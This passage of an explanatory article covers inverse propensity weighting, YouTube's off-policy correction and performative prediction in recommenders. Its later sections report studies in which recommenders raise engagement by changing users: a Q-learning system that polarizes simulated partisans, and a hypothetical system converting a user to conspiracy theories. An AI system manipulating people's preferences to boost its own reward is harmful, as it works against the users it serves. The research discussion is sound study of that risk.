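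Engineers also have to decide which kind of selection to remove. When people choose which films to rate, their choice distorts the ratings. Chaney and colleagues argue that when the data are clicks, the user's choice is what the recommender is trying to predict. The propensity should then cover the system's decision to show the item but not the user's decision to click on it.

### The cost in variance

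An unbiased estimate is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. For an item with click probability c and propensity p, the variance of the IPW estimate after n impressions is

(c / p − c²) / n

The first term grows quickly as p shrinks. For item B, with a click probability of 0.6 and 1,000 impressions in total, the typical error (one standard deviation) is:

| B's propensity | Weight of each click | Typical error of the estimate |
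|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.77 |

In the last row, B appears about once. More than half the time it gets no clicks, so the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1.

Real catalogues have many such items. Saito trained weighted matrix factorization on MovieLens, first with all the films and then without those that had few ratings. Among all the films, the least popular film's propensity was 0.0017 times the most popular film's. Among films with at least 50 ratings, the ratio was 0.086. The model performed worse when the propensities were more uneven.

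The simplest remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity and so a maximum weight. If the minimum is 0.2, clicks on B count five times instead of ten, and the typical error of the estimate for B halves. But that estimate now averages 0.3, so A again scores higher than B. Clipping brings back some of the bias that IPW was meant to remove, and engineers have to choose how much to accept.

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the recorded weights instead of the number of pairs. Suppose B appears 110 times in the 1,000 impressions and gets 66 clicks. Plain IPW estimates its appeal at 0.66, because it divides the clicks by the expected 100 appearances. Self-normalization gives 660 / 1,100 = 0.6. It reduces B's typical error from 0.08 to 0.05, but generally introduces a small bias.

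Doubly robust estimation combines IPW with a model that guesses the missing responses. It averages the following over all pairs, where g is the model's guess:

g(u, i) + O(u, i) × (δ(u, i) − g(u, i)) / P(u, i)

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 0.55 for B. The log has 60 clicks, 5 more than predicted. Dividing those 5 clicks by the propensity of 0.1 gives 50 clicks per 1,000 impressions, which raises the estimate to 0.60. If the engineer wrongly sets the propensity to 0.2, the estimate is still 0.575, whereas plain IPW gives 0.3. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. It doesn't guarantee this if both are wrong.

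A related method subtracts a constant from every response before weighting and adds it back afterwards. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the constant that minimizes the variance, and reports smaller errors than the usual self-normalized and doubly robust estimators give. Saito instead dropped the weights from the final training step. Two recommenders predict the missing ratings, and a third learns only from the predictions on which they roughly agree. When the first two used popularity-based propensities, this method reduced the error on Yahoo from 1.940 to 1.458.

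All of these methods work with whatever the log contains, but a small share of random traffic improves the log itself. If a policy always shows A but picks between A and B at random in 5% of impressions, B's propensity rises from zero to 0.025. The typical error in the estimate for B is then 0.15 after 1,000 impressions and 0.015 after 100,000. The drawback is that some users see items the system would not have chosen for them.

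### The correction at YouTube

IPW as described so far estimates what would happen if every item had an equal chance. A company usually wants to know how a particular new policy would do, and for this it can use a more general weight:

weight = probability that the new policy shows the item / probability that the old policy showed it

If the old policy showed B 10% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each response to B counts five times. Reweighting data from one policy to evaluate or train another is called off-policy correction. The overlap requirement is easier to meet here because the old policy only needs to have shown the items that the new one would show.

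Chen and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting in a YouTube recommender trained by reinforcement learning. They first simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy showed the worst item most often and the best item least. Without the weighting, the new policy chose each item in proportion to its value times how often the old policy had shown it. It chose the items worth 5 and 6 points most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. With the weighting, it learned to choose the best item.

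On the real site, the log came from many recommenders, and Chen and colleagues could not record all of their probabilities. They trained a neural network to estimate how likely the mixture of recommenders was to show each video to a given user. Some recommenders followed fixed rules, so their probabilities were 0 or 1. But different recommenders made different choices for similar users, so the mixture behaved somewhat like a random policy.

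A recommendation also affects what happens later in the visit. A full correction multiplies the weights of all the later recommendations, and the product can become extreme. For example, five weights of 3 multiply to 243. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current recommendation, accepting a slight bias, and capped it at about 20.

They also adapted the method to a page of several videos. The standard correction trains the policy to find the single best video, so it may put almost all its probability on one. If the system draws K times from a policy that gives a video probability π, the video appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. The Top-K correction therefore multiplies the usual weight by

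K × (1 − π)^(K − 1)

With K set to 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1%, about 3 at 10%, and almost zero at 50%. Training raises a promising video's probability until the video is likely to appear on the page, then leaves the remaining probability for other videos.

Chen and colleagues tested these changes on YouTube users:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
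|---|---|---|
| Adding the standard correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Moving from the standard to the Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 150 | −0.52% | not reported |
| Training on data from a partly random policy, shown to 5% of users | +0.07% | not reported |

The drop after raising the cap shows that variance matters in practice. With larger weights, a few lucky responses can distort what the model learns. To collect the partly random data, the team sampled from videos that the model already rated highly, because sampling from the whole catalogue could have produced inappropriate recommendations. The sampling alone had no detectable effect on viewing time.

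With the standard correction, the share of nominated videos from outside the top ranks almost tripled. This is the clearest sign that weighting counteracts popularity amplification in a working system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this figure compares the standard correction with no correction, so it is not an effect of the Top-K version. It also warns against adding up the effects of successive changes, since each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

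The threefold rise was in nominations, not exposures. The system was one of many that proposed candidates to a separate ranking model, which decided what users saw. Only a small share of users received the corrected policy, so nearly all its training data still came from the old one. The test therefore shows how the correction changes a policy trained on an existing log, but not what happens after the corrected policy has produced its own logs for months.

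In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) restored some of the later weights that Chen and colleagues had dropped. They trained a music recommender on listening sessions, rewarding it mainly for likes and slightly for the share of each track that people played. Keeping several weights gave higher estimated rewards than keeping one. Those estimates came from a doubly robust method and a model of how listeners respond, not from a test on real listeners.

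*Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) lets propensities vary over time, and *PUID* (2026) addresses hidden causes that affect users differently. Both refine the weights, but setting appropriate propensities remains difficult. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as a major challenge.

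### Weighting inside the loop

In the earlier example of two equally appealing videos, the policy based on squared clicks showed A 69 times in the first 100 exposures and B 31 times. A got about 35 new clicks and B about 15. Dividing each video's new clicks by its propensity (0.69 for A and 0.31 for B) gives about 50 for both. A policy based on those estimates would show A and B equally often, regardless of A's early luck.

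In a single run, chance would leave some gap between the two estimates. That gap tends to shrink as the log grows, while the gap in click totals keeps growing. Weighting also doesn't make all items equally popular. If viewers actually preferred B, an accurate policy would show it more often.

In a preliminary trial by Chaney and colleagues, weighting raised users' utility and reduced homogenization. They give no figures and leave a full study to future work, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size. They also advise companies to log information about the recommender in use alongside what users do, because engineers need that information to calculate the weights later.

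IPW can lose the data it needs if the policy always acts on its latest estimates. Once the weighted estimates rank B above A, a policy that shows only B will stop collecting responses to A. If that ranking was wrong, later logs won't contain the data needed to detect the mistake. A policy that shows only the video with the most clicks has this problem from the start. A system that relies on IPW therefore has to keep some randomness in its recommendations for as long as it retrains.

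Chaney and colleagues held users' tastes fixed, as the example of the two videos does. If tastes are fixed, a response recorded last month still shows what the user wants today, and the log's main fault is that it overrepresents some responses and underrepresents others. IPW corrects that fault if the policy gave every item a nonzero chance of being shown and the propensities are accurate.

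## Why can reweighting not correct for changes in what users want?

If a policy changes what people want, an engineer who perfectly corrects the log with inverse propensity weighting may still not learn what would have happened under a different policy.

The system in the example showed item A 90% of the time to a user who liked A with probability 0.5 and item B with probability 0.6. Suppose that after months of seeing mostly A, this user likes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4. The system then records another 1,000 impressions under the same policy.

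| | First log | Second log | Both logs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on A | 450 | 630 | 1,080 |
| Clicks on B | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Weighted estimate for A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Weighted estimate for B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each log's weighted estimates are correct for the time when the system recorded it, but the two sets rank the items in opposite orders. Pooling the logs gives 0.6 and 0.5, a pair of estimates that was not correct at either time.

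The logs also contain no evidence of why the order reversed. The user's tastes may have changed for reasons unrelated to the recommender, in which case they would have reached 0.7 and 0.4 under any policy. Or months of exposure to A may have caused the change, and a policy that showed B 90% of the time would have led to 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. Both explanations predict the same two logs. Reweighting uses only those logs, so it gives the same result whichever explanation is true.

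The difference matters to an engineer choosing between the current policy and one that shows B 90% of the time. From the second log, the engineer would estimate that the B-heavy policy would get 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43 clicks per impression, against 0.67 for the current one. But if exposure caused the change, a site that had shown mostly B from the start would now get 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75.

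### Responses that depend on earlier exposures

Let h be a user's history, meaning everything the system has shown the user so far and how the user responded. Let c(i, h) be the probability that a user with history h clicks on item i. Weighting each impression separately estimates the click rate of a new policy as

sum over h of P_old(h) × sum over i of π_new(i | h) × c(i, h)

where P_old(h) is how often history h occurs under the old policy and π_new(i | h) is the probability that the new policy shows item i after that history. Once the new policy has been running for a while, its actual click rate is

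sum over h of P_new(h) × sum over i of π_new(i | h) × c(i, h)

The weights adjust how often each item appears, but the users in the calculation still have the histories that the old policy gave them. This makes no difference if c(i, h) depends only on the item. But if people's tastes depend on what they have seen, the estimate describes how users shaped by the old policy would respond to the first few recommendations from the new one.

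Matveev and colleagues note that the usual methods for one-step problems assume that the context of each decision is independent of the system's own actions. In a recommender, that context includes the user. A more general version of this condition, which Luo and colleagues describe as the most fundamental assumption in causal inference, is that a treatment given to one unit must not affect the outcome for another. The same person at a later time counts as a different unit, so the assumption fails if a tennis clip on Monday makes someone keener on tennis by Thursday.

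Random exposure doesn't solve the problem. If a site picks items at random in 5% of impressions, the people who see those items have tastes formed by the other 95%. If it shows some users only random items, it learns what people want after seeing a random mix. Suppose an even mix of A and B would leave the user's tastes at 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. The random log would give those numbers correctly, but they would be wrong for a user who had seen mostly A or mostly B.

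In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a random recommender to approximate having no recommender, and call the preference changes that occur under it natural preference shifts. They also write that any recommender policy will have some influence on preferences, as random recommendations did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues.

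A company could put some new users on the B-heavy policy for months and see what they come to like. This would reveal the 0.3 and 0.8, subject to the interference between groups that affects all such trials. But it requires running the policy on real people, and off-policy correction is attractive mainly because it avoids that.

### Propensities that change over time

Some newer methods let propensities vary over time. They solve a real problem, but a different one.

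Suppose someone would give a film five stars in the year it comes out and three stars ten years later, an average of four over the two periods. The rating has an 80% chance of being logged in the first period and a 20% chance in the second. Over many such users, the logged ratings average 4.6, because most date from when the film was new. A single propensity for the film can't correct this, because it gives early and late ratings the same weight. Dividing each rating by the propensity for its own period gives the correct average of four.

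Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2021) prove in *It Is Different When Items Are Older* that, in general, weighting with fixed propensities is biased if both preferences and selection change, while weighting with accurate propensities for each period is not. They tested this on about 100,000 MovieLens ratings, dividing films into seven age groups. On the ratings as recorded, taking a film's age into account barely improved predictions. After weighting for selection, the mean squared error fell from 1.29 with ordinary matrix factorization to 1.07 with the best age-aware model. Predicting each film's average rating gave 1.14, so part of that improvement reflects how badly ordinary matrix factorization did.

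Huang and colleagues could not test the full method against real ratings of randomly chosen items, because the public datasets with such ratings lack dates, so they used a simulation fitted to MovieLens. In both their proof and their simulation, a user's rating of a film at a given age is fixed, whatever the user has watched in the meantime.

The method in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, from 2026, estimates the probability that a user saw an item at a particular moment. It is meant for sites that have no record of exposures, so it has to make assumptions about them. If a user clicked on an item, it assumes that the user probably also saw a similar item and a popular one at about that time, and that the site also showed the same item at a slightly different moment. It trains a model of exposure on these assumed cases and on randomly chosen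 negative ones. The weight on each click is then

e^(−μ × time since the user's previous interaction) / estimated exposure probability

with a minimum value for the probability. The top line is meant to emphasize recent behaviour, and μ sets how strongly.

With the method added, an attention-based recommender ranked the user's actual choice in its top ten in 55.6% of cases on MovieLens data, up from 49.5%. Removing just the time information reduced this only to 55.5%. With a diffusion-based recommender, removing it lowered the share more, from 67.1% to 65.8%. These tests measure how well a model predicts interactions held back from the same log, so they can't show how users would have changed under another policy.

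Applied to A and B, a time-aware method could account for the first log being out of date and rank A above B, which would be correct for the user as they are now. But the method estimates what would have happened if one exposure had been different, such as if the user had seen a similar item, and the user's past had stayed the same. To find the 0.3 and 0.8, it would have to estimate what would have happened if the user's whole past had been different.

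### Weighting whole histories

One form of reweighting does adjust the whole history of what users were shown. Suppose 1,000 users each see two items in a row, and the system picks A or B at random each time. If the first item was A, users like the second with probability 0.7 if it is A and 0.4 if it is B. If the first item was B, those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. An engineer wants to know how users would respond to the second item if the system always showed B.

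About 500 of the 1,000 users see B second. The 250 who saw A first click 100 times, and the 250 who saw B first click 200 times. Weighting single impressions uses all 300 clicks. B had a 50% chance of appearing, so each click counts twice, which gives 600 clicks per 1,000 users, or 0.6. Weighting whole histories uses only the 250 users who saw B both times. That history had a probability of 1/4, so each of their 200 clicks counts four times, which gives 800 clicks per 1,000 users, or 0.8. This estimate is correct because it includes the effect of the first B on users' taste for the second.

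In general, the weight of a history is a product with one factor for every recommendation in it:

weight = product over all steps of [π_new(item shown | history so far) / π_old(item shown | history so far)]

Reweighting complete histories works without any theory of how tastes change. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the user's responses. A user with a given past responds to a given item in the same way under either policy, so the response probabilities cancel when one history's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the old one. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the resulting estimate is unbiased however many states a user might be in. So a platform with many users, known propensities and some chance of showing every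 relevant sequence of items could, in principle, estimate a policy's total effect, including its effect on tastes.

Reweighting long histories takes a lot of data. If the old policy chose between A and B at random, a particular sequence of 20 items appears once in 2^20 histories, or about once in a million. A sequence of 30 appears about once in a billion, so a platform with a billion users would have only about one example on average. Reweighting needs less data if the new policy is similar to the old one. The table shows the average squared weight, which is roughly the number of logged histories that carry as much information as one history collected by running the new policy.

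| New policy, if the log shows A and B equally often | 20 recommendations | 100 recommendations | 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows B 60% of the time | 2.2 | 50 | 10^17 |
| Shows B 90% of the time | 20,000 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^215 |
| Always shows B | 1 million | 10^30 | 10^301 |

Whole-history weighting is therefore practical for small changes over short periods. Tastes probably change over hundreds or thousands of recommendations, and a real catalogue has far more than two items. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the 2019 YouTube recommender chose from around a million videos. If it had picked videos at random, a given sequence of two would have appeared in about one in a trillion histories.

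Better statistical methods can reduce the variance of reweighting, but only up to a point. Jiang and Li extended doubly robust estimation to sequences of decisions. With a good model of people's responses, their method removes the part of the variance that comes from the old policy's random choice of items. The rest comes from the unpredictability of people's responses, and Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased method can remove it if the engineer has no basis for treating different histories as equivalent. Suppose the engineer wants to estimate the chance of a click on the 20th item under the policy that always shows B, and the true chance is 0.8. By their formula, any unbiased estimate from a million random histories has a typical error of at least 0.41. With a billion histories, that minimum falls to 0.013.

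Treating histories as equivalent can greatly reduce the data needed. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, illustrate this with positions arranged in a circle. The old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one anticlockwise. The weights on whole paths soon become extreme, yet both policies visit every position equally often in the long run. If the reward depends only on the current position and move, the engineer needs only the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a single move. More generally, their method weights each state by how often the new policy would visit it relative to the old one, and estimates those ratios from the old policy's data.

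This method requires the engineer to observe a state that contains everything about the past that matters for the future. This is easy when the state is a position on a circle, but a recommender's state would have to include what the user currently wants, which isn't in the log. If the engineer uses the complete history as the state, hardly any two users ever share a state, and the method loses its advantage. A shorter summary, such as the last 50 clicks, restores the advantage if users with the same 50 clicks respond alike from then on.

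Working systems multiply only a limited number of weights. The YouTube recommender used a single weight. Matveev and colleagues used up to ten, and got slightly lower estimates of reward with fifteen. They also capped the product of the weights at 0.5, because higher caps made the recommender worse at retrieving the tracks that people went on to play. With that cap, a sequence of tracks that the new policy makes a hundred times more likely gets the same weight as one it makes half as likely.

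Their system also counts future rewards only within a listening session, which ends as soon as the user picks a track independently. It discounts later rewards by 10% per track, so a like 50 tracks from now counts about 0.5% as much as one now. These choices make training more stable, but they exclude any change in taste that takes weeks.

The alternative is to model how preferences change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a neural network on past interactions to predict how a user's preferences would change under a policy the user had never experienced. This takes far less data than whole-history weighting, but it requires an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, and the network has to extrapolate to histories unlike any in its training data. In a simulation, its predictions were nearly as good as those made with the simulation's true rules, but that comparison is impossible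 on a real platform, where nobody knows the true rules.

### Retraining can settle on the worse policy

In the example of A and B, frequent retraining may never lead to the best policy, even though weighting keeps the recommender's estimates up to date. Suppose the site can show either item 90% of the time and the other 10%, and after each retraining it favours the item with the higher weighted estimate. If it retrains on the first log, B leads by 0.6 to 0.5, so the site switches to B. Suppose the user's tastes then move to 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. B stays ahead in every later log, so the site keeps favouring it and gets 0.75 clicks per impression. If the site instead waits for the second log, A leads by 0.7 to 0.4. A then stays ahead in every later log, so the site keeps favouring A and gets 0.67 clicks per impression.

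Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and recommendations that shape preferences are one of their examples. Let D(θ) be the data that result from deploying model θ. They distinguish two properties:

θ is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ)

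θ is optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower average loss on D(θ′), the data that θ′ itself would produce

Once a model is stable, retraining no longer changes it. If the loss is the share of impressions without a click, the A-heavy policy has a loss of 0.33 and the B-heavy policy 0.25. Both are stable, because each is the better choice for the tastes it produces, but only the B-heavy policy is optimal. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

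Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin that can be adapted to clicks. Suppose a site predicts how often tennis fans will click on tennis clips. If it predicts 50%, they click 70% of the time, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true rate by 0.2 points. Retraining moves the prediction from 50% to 70%, then to 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%. At 75% the prediction matches the true rate, so the model is stable.

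But the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 83%. Making that prediction raises the true click rate to 77%, so it is wrong by nearly seven points, while the stable prediction of 75% is exactly right. The 83% prediction still has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because people who click 77% of the time are a little more predictable than people who click 75% of the time. "Optimal" therefore means only that the model minimizes its own loss, which it can do by changing people in ways that need not be good for them.

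Stable and optimal models are close together if people respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a suitably smooth and curved loss function, retraining then converges quickly to a single stable model, whose distance from the optimum is at most proportional to the strength of the response. If the response is strong, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so each retraining reverses the last. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which a developer can search for the optimum directly.

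The theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, but in the example, the same A-heavy policy produced tastes of 0.5 and 0.6 early on and 0.7 and 0.4 later. The theory can describe where tastes settle under each policy but not how they get there, so it can't explain why retraining early leads to B and retraining late leads to A.

### Whose judgement should count?

Suppose an engineer had unlimited data and could estimate the total effect of every policy exactly. The A-heavy policy would score 0.67 clicks per impression and the B-heavy policy 0.75. Each score comes from a user whom that policy has changed. The same two policies look different to the same person at other points:

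| Whose tastes | A-heavy policy | B-heavy policy |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the start | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| The user after months of A | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| The user after months of B | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The engineer compares 0.67 from the second row with 0.75 from the third. This comparison happens to favour B, as the user did at the start, but a small change in the numbers reverses it. If months of B had led to tastes of 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.3 and 0.8, the B-heavy policy would score 0.66, below the A-heavy one. The A-heavy policy would win because it was slightly better at getting the user to like what it shows, even though the user at the start would still have preferred more of B.

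The estimate correctly predicts how many clicks each policy would get, but clicks from people with different tastes don't measure success by the same standard. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. The example of A and B is ambiguous because the user after months of A would choose differently from the other two.

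In a starker case they give, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who at first wants never to see them. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes him so that he rates every later one at +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will always choose to convert him. Whole-history weighting with enough data would estimate that sum accurately, and so would recommend the conversion.

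Even if the system's description of the world included Bob's preferences, so that it could predict exactly how he will change, the designer would still have to decide which of his preferences should count. The designer can't always side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. If the numbers stayed the same but the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many parents would choose the lessons.

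## Can a system be designed to account for its effect on preferences?

Engineers can build a recommender that predicts how it will change people's preferences and gives up some engagement to limit the change, and researchers have made this work in simulation. Someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable, and no general rule has worked across even a few simple examples.

### What a recommender gains by changing people

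A recommender trained to predict clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the changes an algorithm causes in the data it receives. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. But Krueger and colleagues show that a small adjustment to the training method can lead a system to exploit such changes, even if its performance measure stays the same.

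In one test, a program chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from immediate reward should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future circumstances, much as a recommender might show someone unpopular items to change their tastes.

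With a basic learning algorithm, the programs almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned only from immediate reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Programs that had cooperated were in better circumstances when the programs were ranked, so they were more likely to be copied. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that one program's cooperation benefited the next program, largely removed the effect.

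They also simulated a news site. Users became more interested in whatever type of article appeared at the top, so their interests drifted under any training method. They also used the site more or less depending on how much that article appealed to them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also moved interests faster and further. It increased the drift only among recommenders more than 60% accurate, and the result depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests. Moving programs between environments did not help here.

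A company that tests several recommenders for a few weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement could end up choosing the one that has made its users easiest to please, even if each recommender is optimized only for the next click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that plans ahead. It recommends 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The simulation assumes, based on studies of social media, that seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a rate of 75%.

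Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. The system received only counts of what it had recommended and what the user had clicked, with no information about opinions. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks, and switched to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarize, it showed what they liked.

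Showing the strongly left-wing user some right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. As a rough example, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from this user on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing ones to 75%, showing those eight and then 22 left-wing articles would get about 17.

A much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then stayed with whichever had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that good results don't require manipulation. But about a third of those random articles come from the side opposed to a partisan user, so the simple policy also polarizes people somewhat. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find a manipulative strategy if one works, but the experiment's assumption about polarization is too simple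 to show how well the strategy would work on real people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. One possible remedy is to model a user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, whatever the user clicks. The system then gets no extra reward for changing the user's preferences. But if the user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, the system will still treat them as uninterested. To avoid this, an engineer needs a way to separate the changes the recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway.

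### Predicting the change before deployment

A larger pool of items or more exploration can slow the drift in some models, but neither lets a company predict how a new policy will affect its users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict preference changes, which is meant to let a company simulate a new policy before deploying it. The network learns from logs of the lists that users saw and the items they chose.

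The method relies on a known rule that connects preferences to choices. As in matrix factorization, an item's value to the user is the product u_t · x of two lists of numbers, one for the user's preferences at time t and one for the item. In the experiments, the user picks an item with probability proportional to

(the item's share of the list shown) × e^(β × u_t · x)

where a higher β means less random choices.

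The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. The log doesn't record preferences, so the choice rule converts these probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded choices.

To test a new policy, the engineer has it choose a list for a recorded user, draws a simulated choice from the network's prediction, adds the list and the choice to the user's history, and repeats. Doing this many times gives an estimate of what people would come to want under the policy.

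The engineer then needs a standard for judging the change. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and treat departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the natural preference shift described earlier, which occurs under a random recommender. They measure a policy's departure from a safe shift as

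sum over time of [value of the chosen item to the user − value of the same item under the safe preferences]

If a policy leads someone to value a video at 0.9, but they would have valued it at 0.3 after random recommendations, choosing that video adds 0.6.

One approach trains a policy on the total value of the items it chooses, judged by three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The value under the user's preferences at the time is engagement. With equal weights, the policy in effect maximizes engagement minus a third of the amount by which engagement exceeds the value under each of the other two sets of preferences.

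They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users began near 130 degrees. Their choices were less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table shows the total value of the items that users chose under three policies.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted policy | Long-horizon policy | Long-horizon policy with penalty |
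|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalized policy had the highest total. The short-sighted policy's total was 40% lower, and the long-horizon policy's was 35% below the short-sighted policy's. The long-horizon policy got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-sighted policy moved users in the same direction, though less strongly. Its objective gave it no reason to plan such a change, so the shift was a side effect of pursuing immediate engagement.

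Unsurprisingly, the penalized policy has the highest total, because it was the only one of the three trained to maximize that total. With the penalty, engagement was 30% lower than under the unpenalized long-horizon policy and 8% lower than under the short-sighted one.

Carroll and colleagues obtained these scores by using the simulation's true rules for both training and scoring, but a company would have only the learned model. When the researchers trained policies on the learned model instead, it estimated a total of 15.15 for the penalized policy, close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two policies correctly, but its estimate for the harmful, unpenalized long-horizon policy was 7.17, about twice the true total of 3.36.

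Predictions remained good when Carroll and colleagues used a somewhat inaccurate choice rule, but the network needs logs from many different past policies. They did not test the method on real users, and they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would manipulate people. Real preferences may also depend on beliefs about the world, which could take far more data to learn.

The penalty also discourages some changes that people would welcome. Suppose a good recommender gradually introduces someone to opera, which random recommendations would rarely do. The person's new enthusiasm counts as a departure from both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they prefer to be cautious.

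### Letting the reward function change

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended the standard framework of reinforcement learning by adding a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they rate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The designer then has to choose which reward function should rate each step. Three of the options are:

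real-time reward = sum over steps t of R_θ(t)(step t), using the person's ratings at each moment

initial reward = sum over steps t of R_θ(0)(step t), using the person's ratings at the start

final reward = sum over steps t of R_θ(H)(step t), using the person's ratings at the end

In the earlier example, Bob's rating of a conspiracy theory goes from −100 to 100 once he has seen one. His rating of a step without one goes from 10 to −100. If the exposures stop, he returns to his original state. Over three steps, the two simplest policies score as follows:

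| Whose ratings count | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, leaving Bob alone would still score higher over two steps than converting him, by 20 to 0. Under final reward, converting him scores higher even over a single step, because the converted Bob rates the exposure that converted him at 100.

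Optimizing initial reward protects Bob here, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believed them when the designer learned his preferences, the best policy would be to keep showing them to him. If he then lost interest for an unrelated reason, the system would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model at intervals may not help, because the system will have kept Bob a believer by the time the designer asks again. He may ask for more of the same, and the new reward model would then treat the locked-in preference as his current one.

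Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to write poetry, even after he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that real-time reward can show Bob is better off converted only if ratings from different versions of a person share a common scale and can be added up. In another of their examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the same person rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, but over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influence that neither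 version wants, because the influenced version rates both options higher. Similarly, a recommender trained on clicks could increase its reward by making people more prone to click, whether or not they prefer what it shows them.

### How far ahead should a system look?

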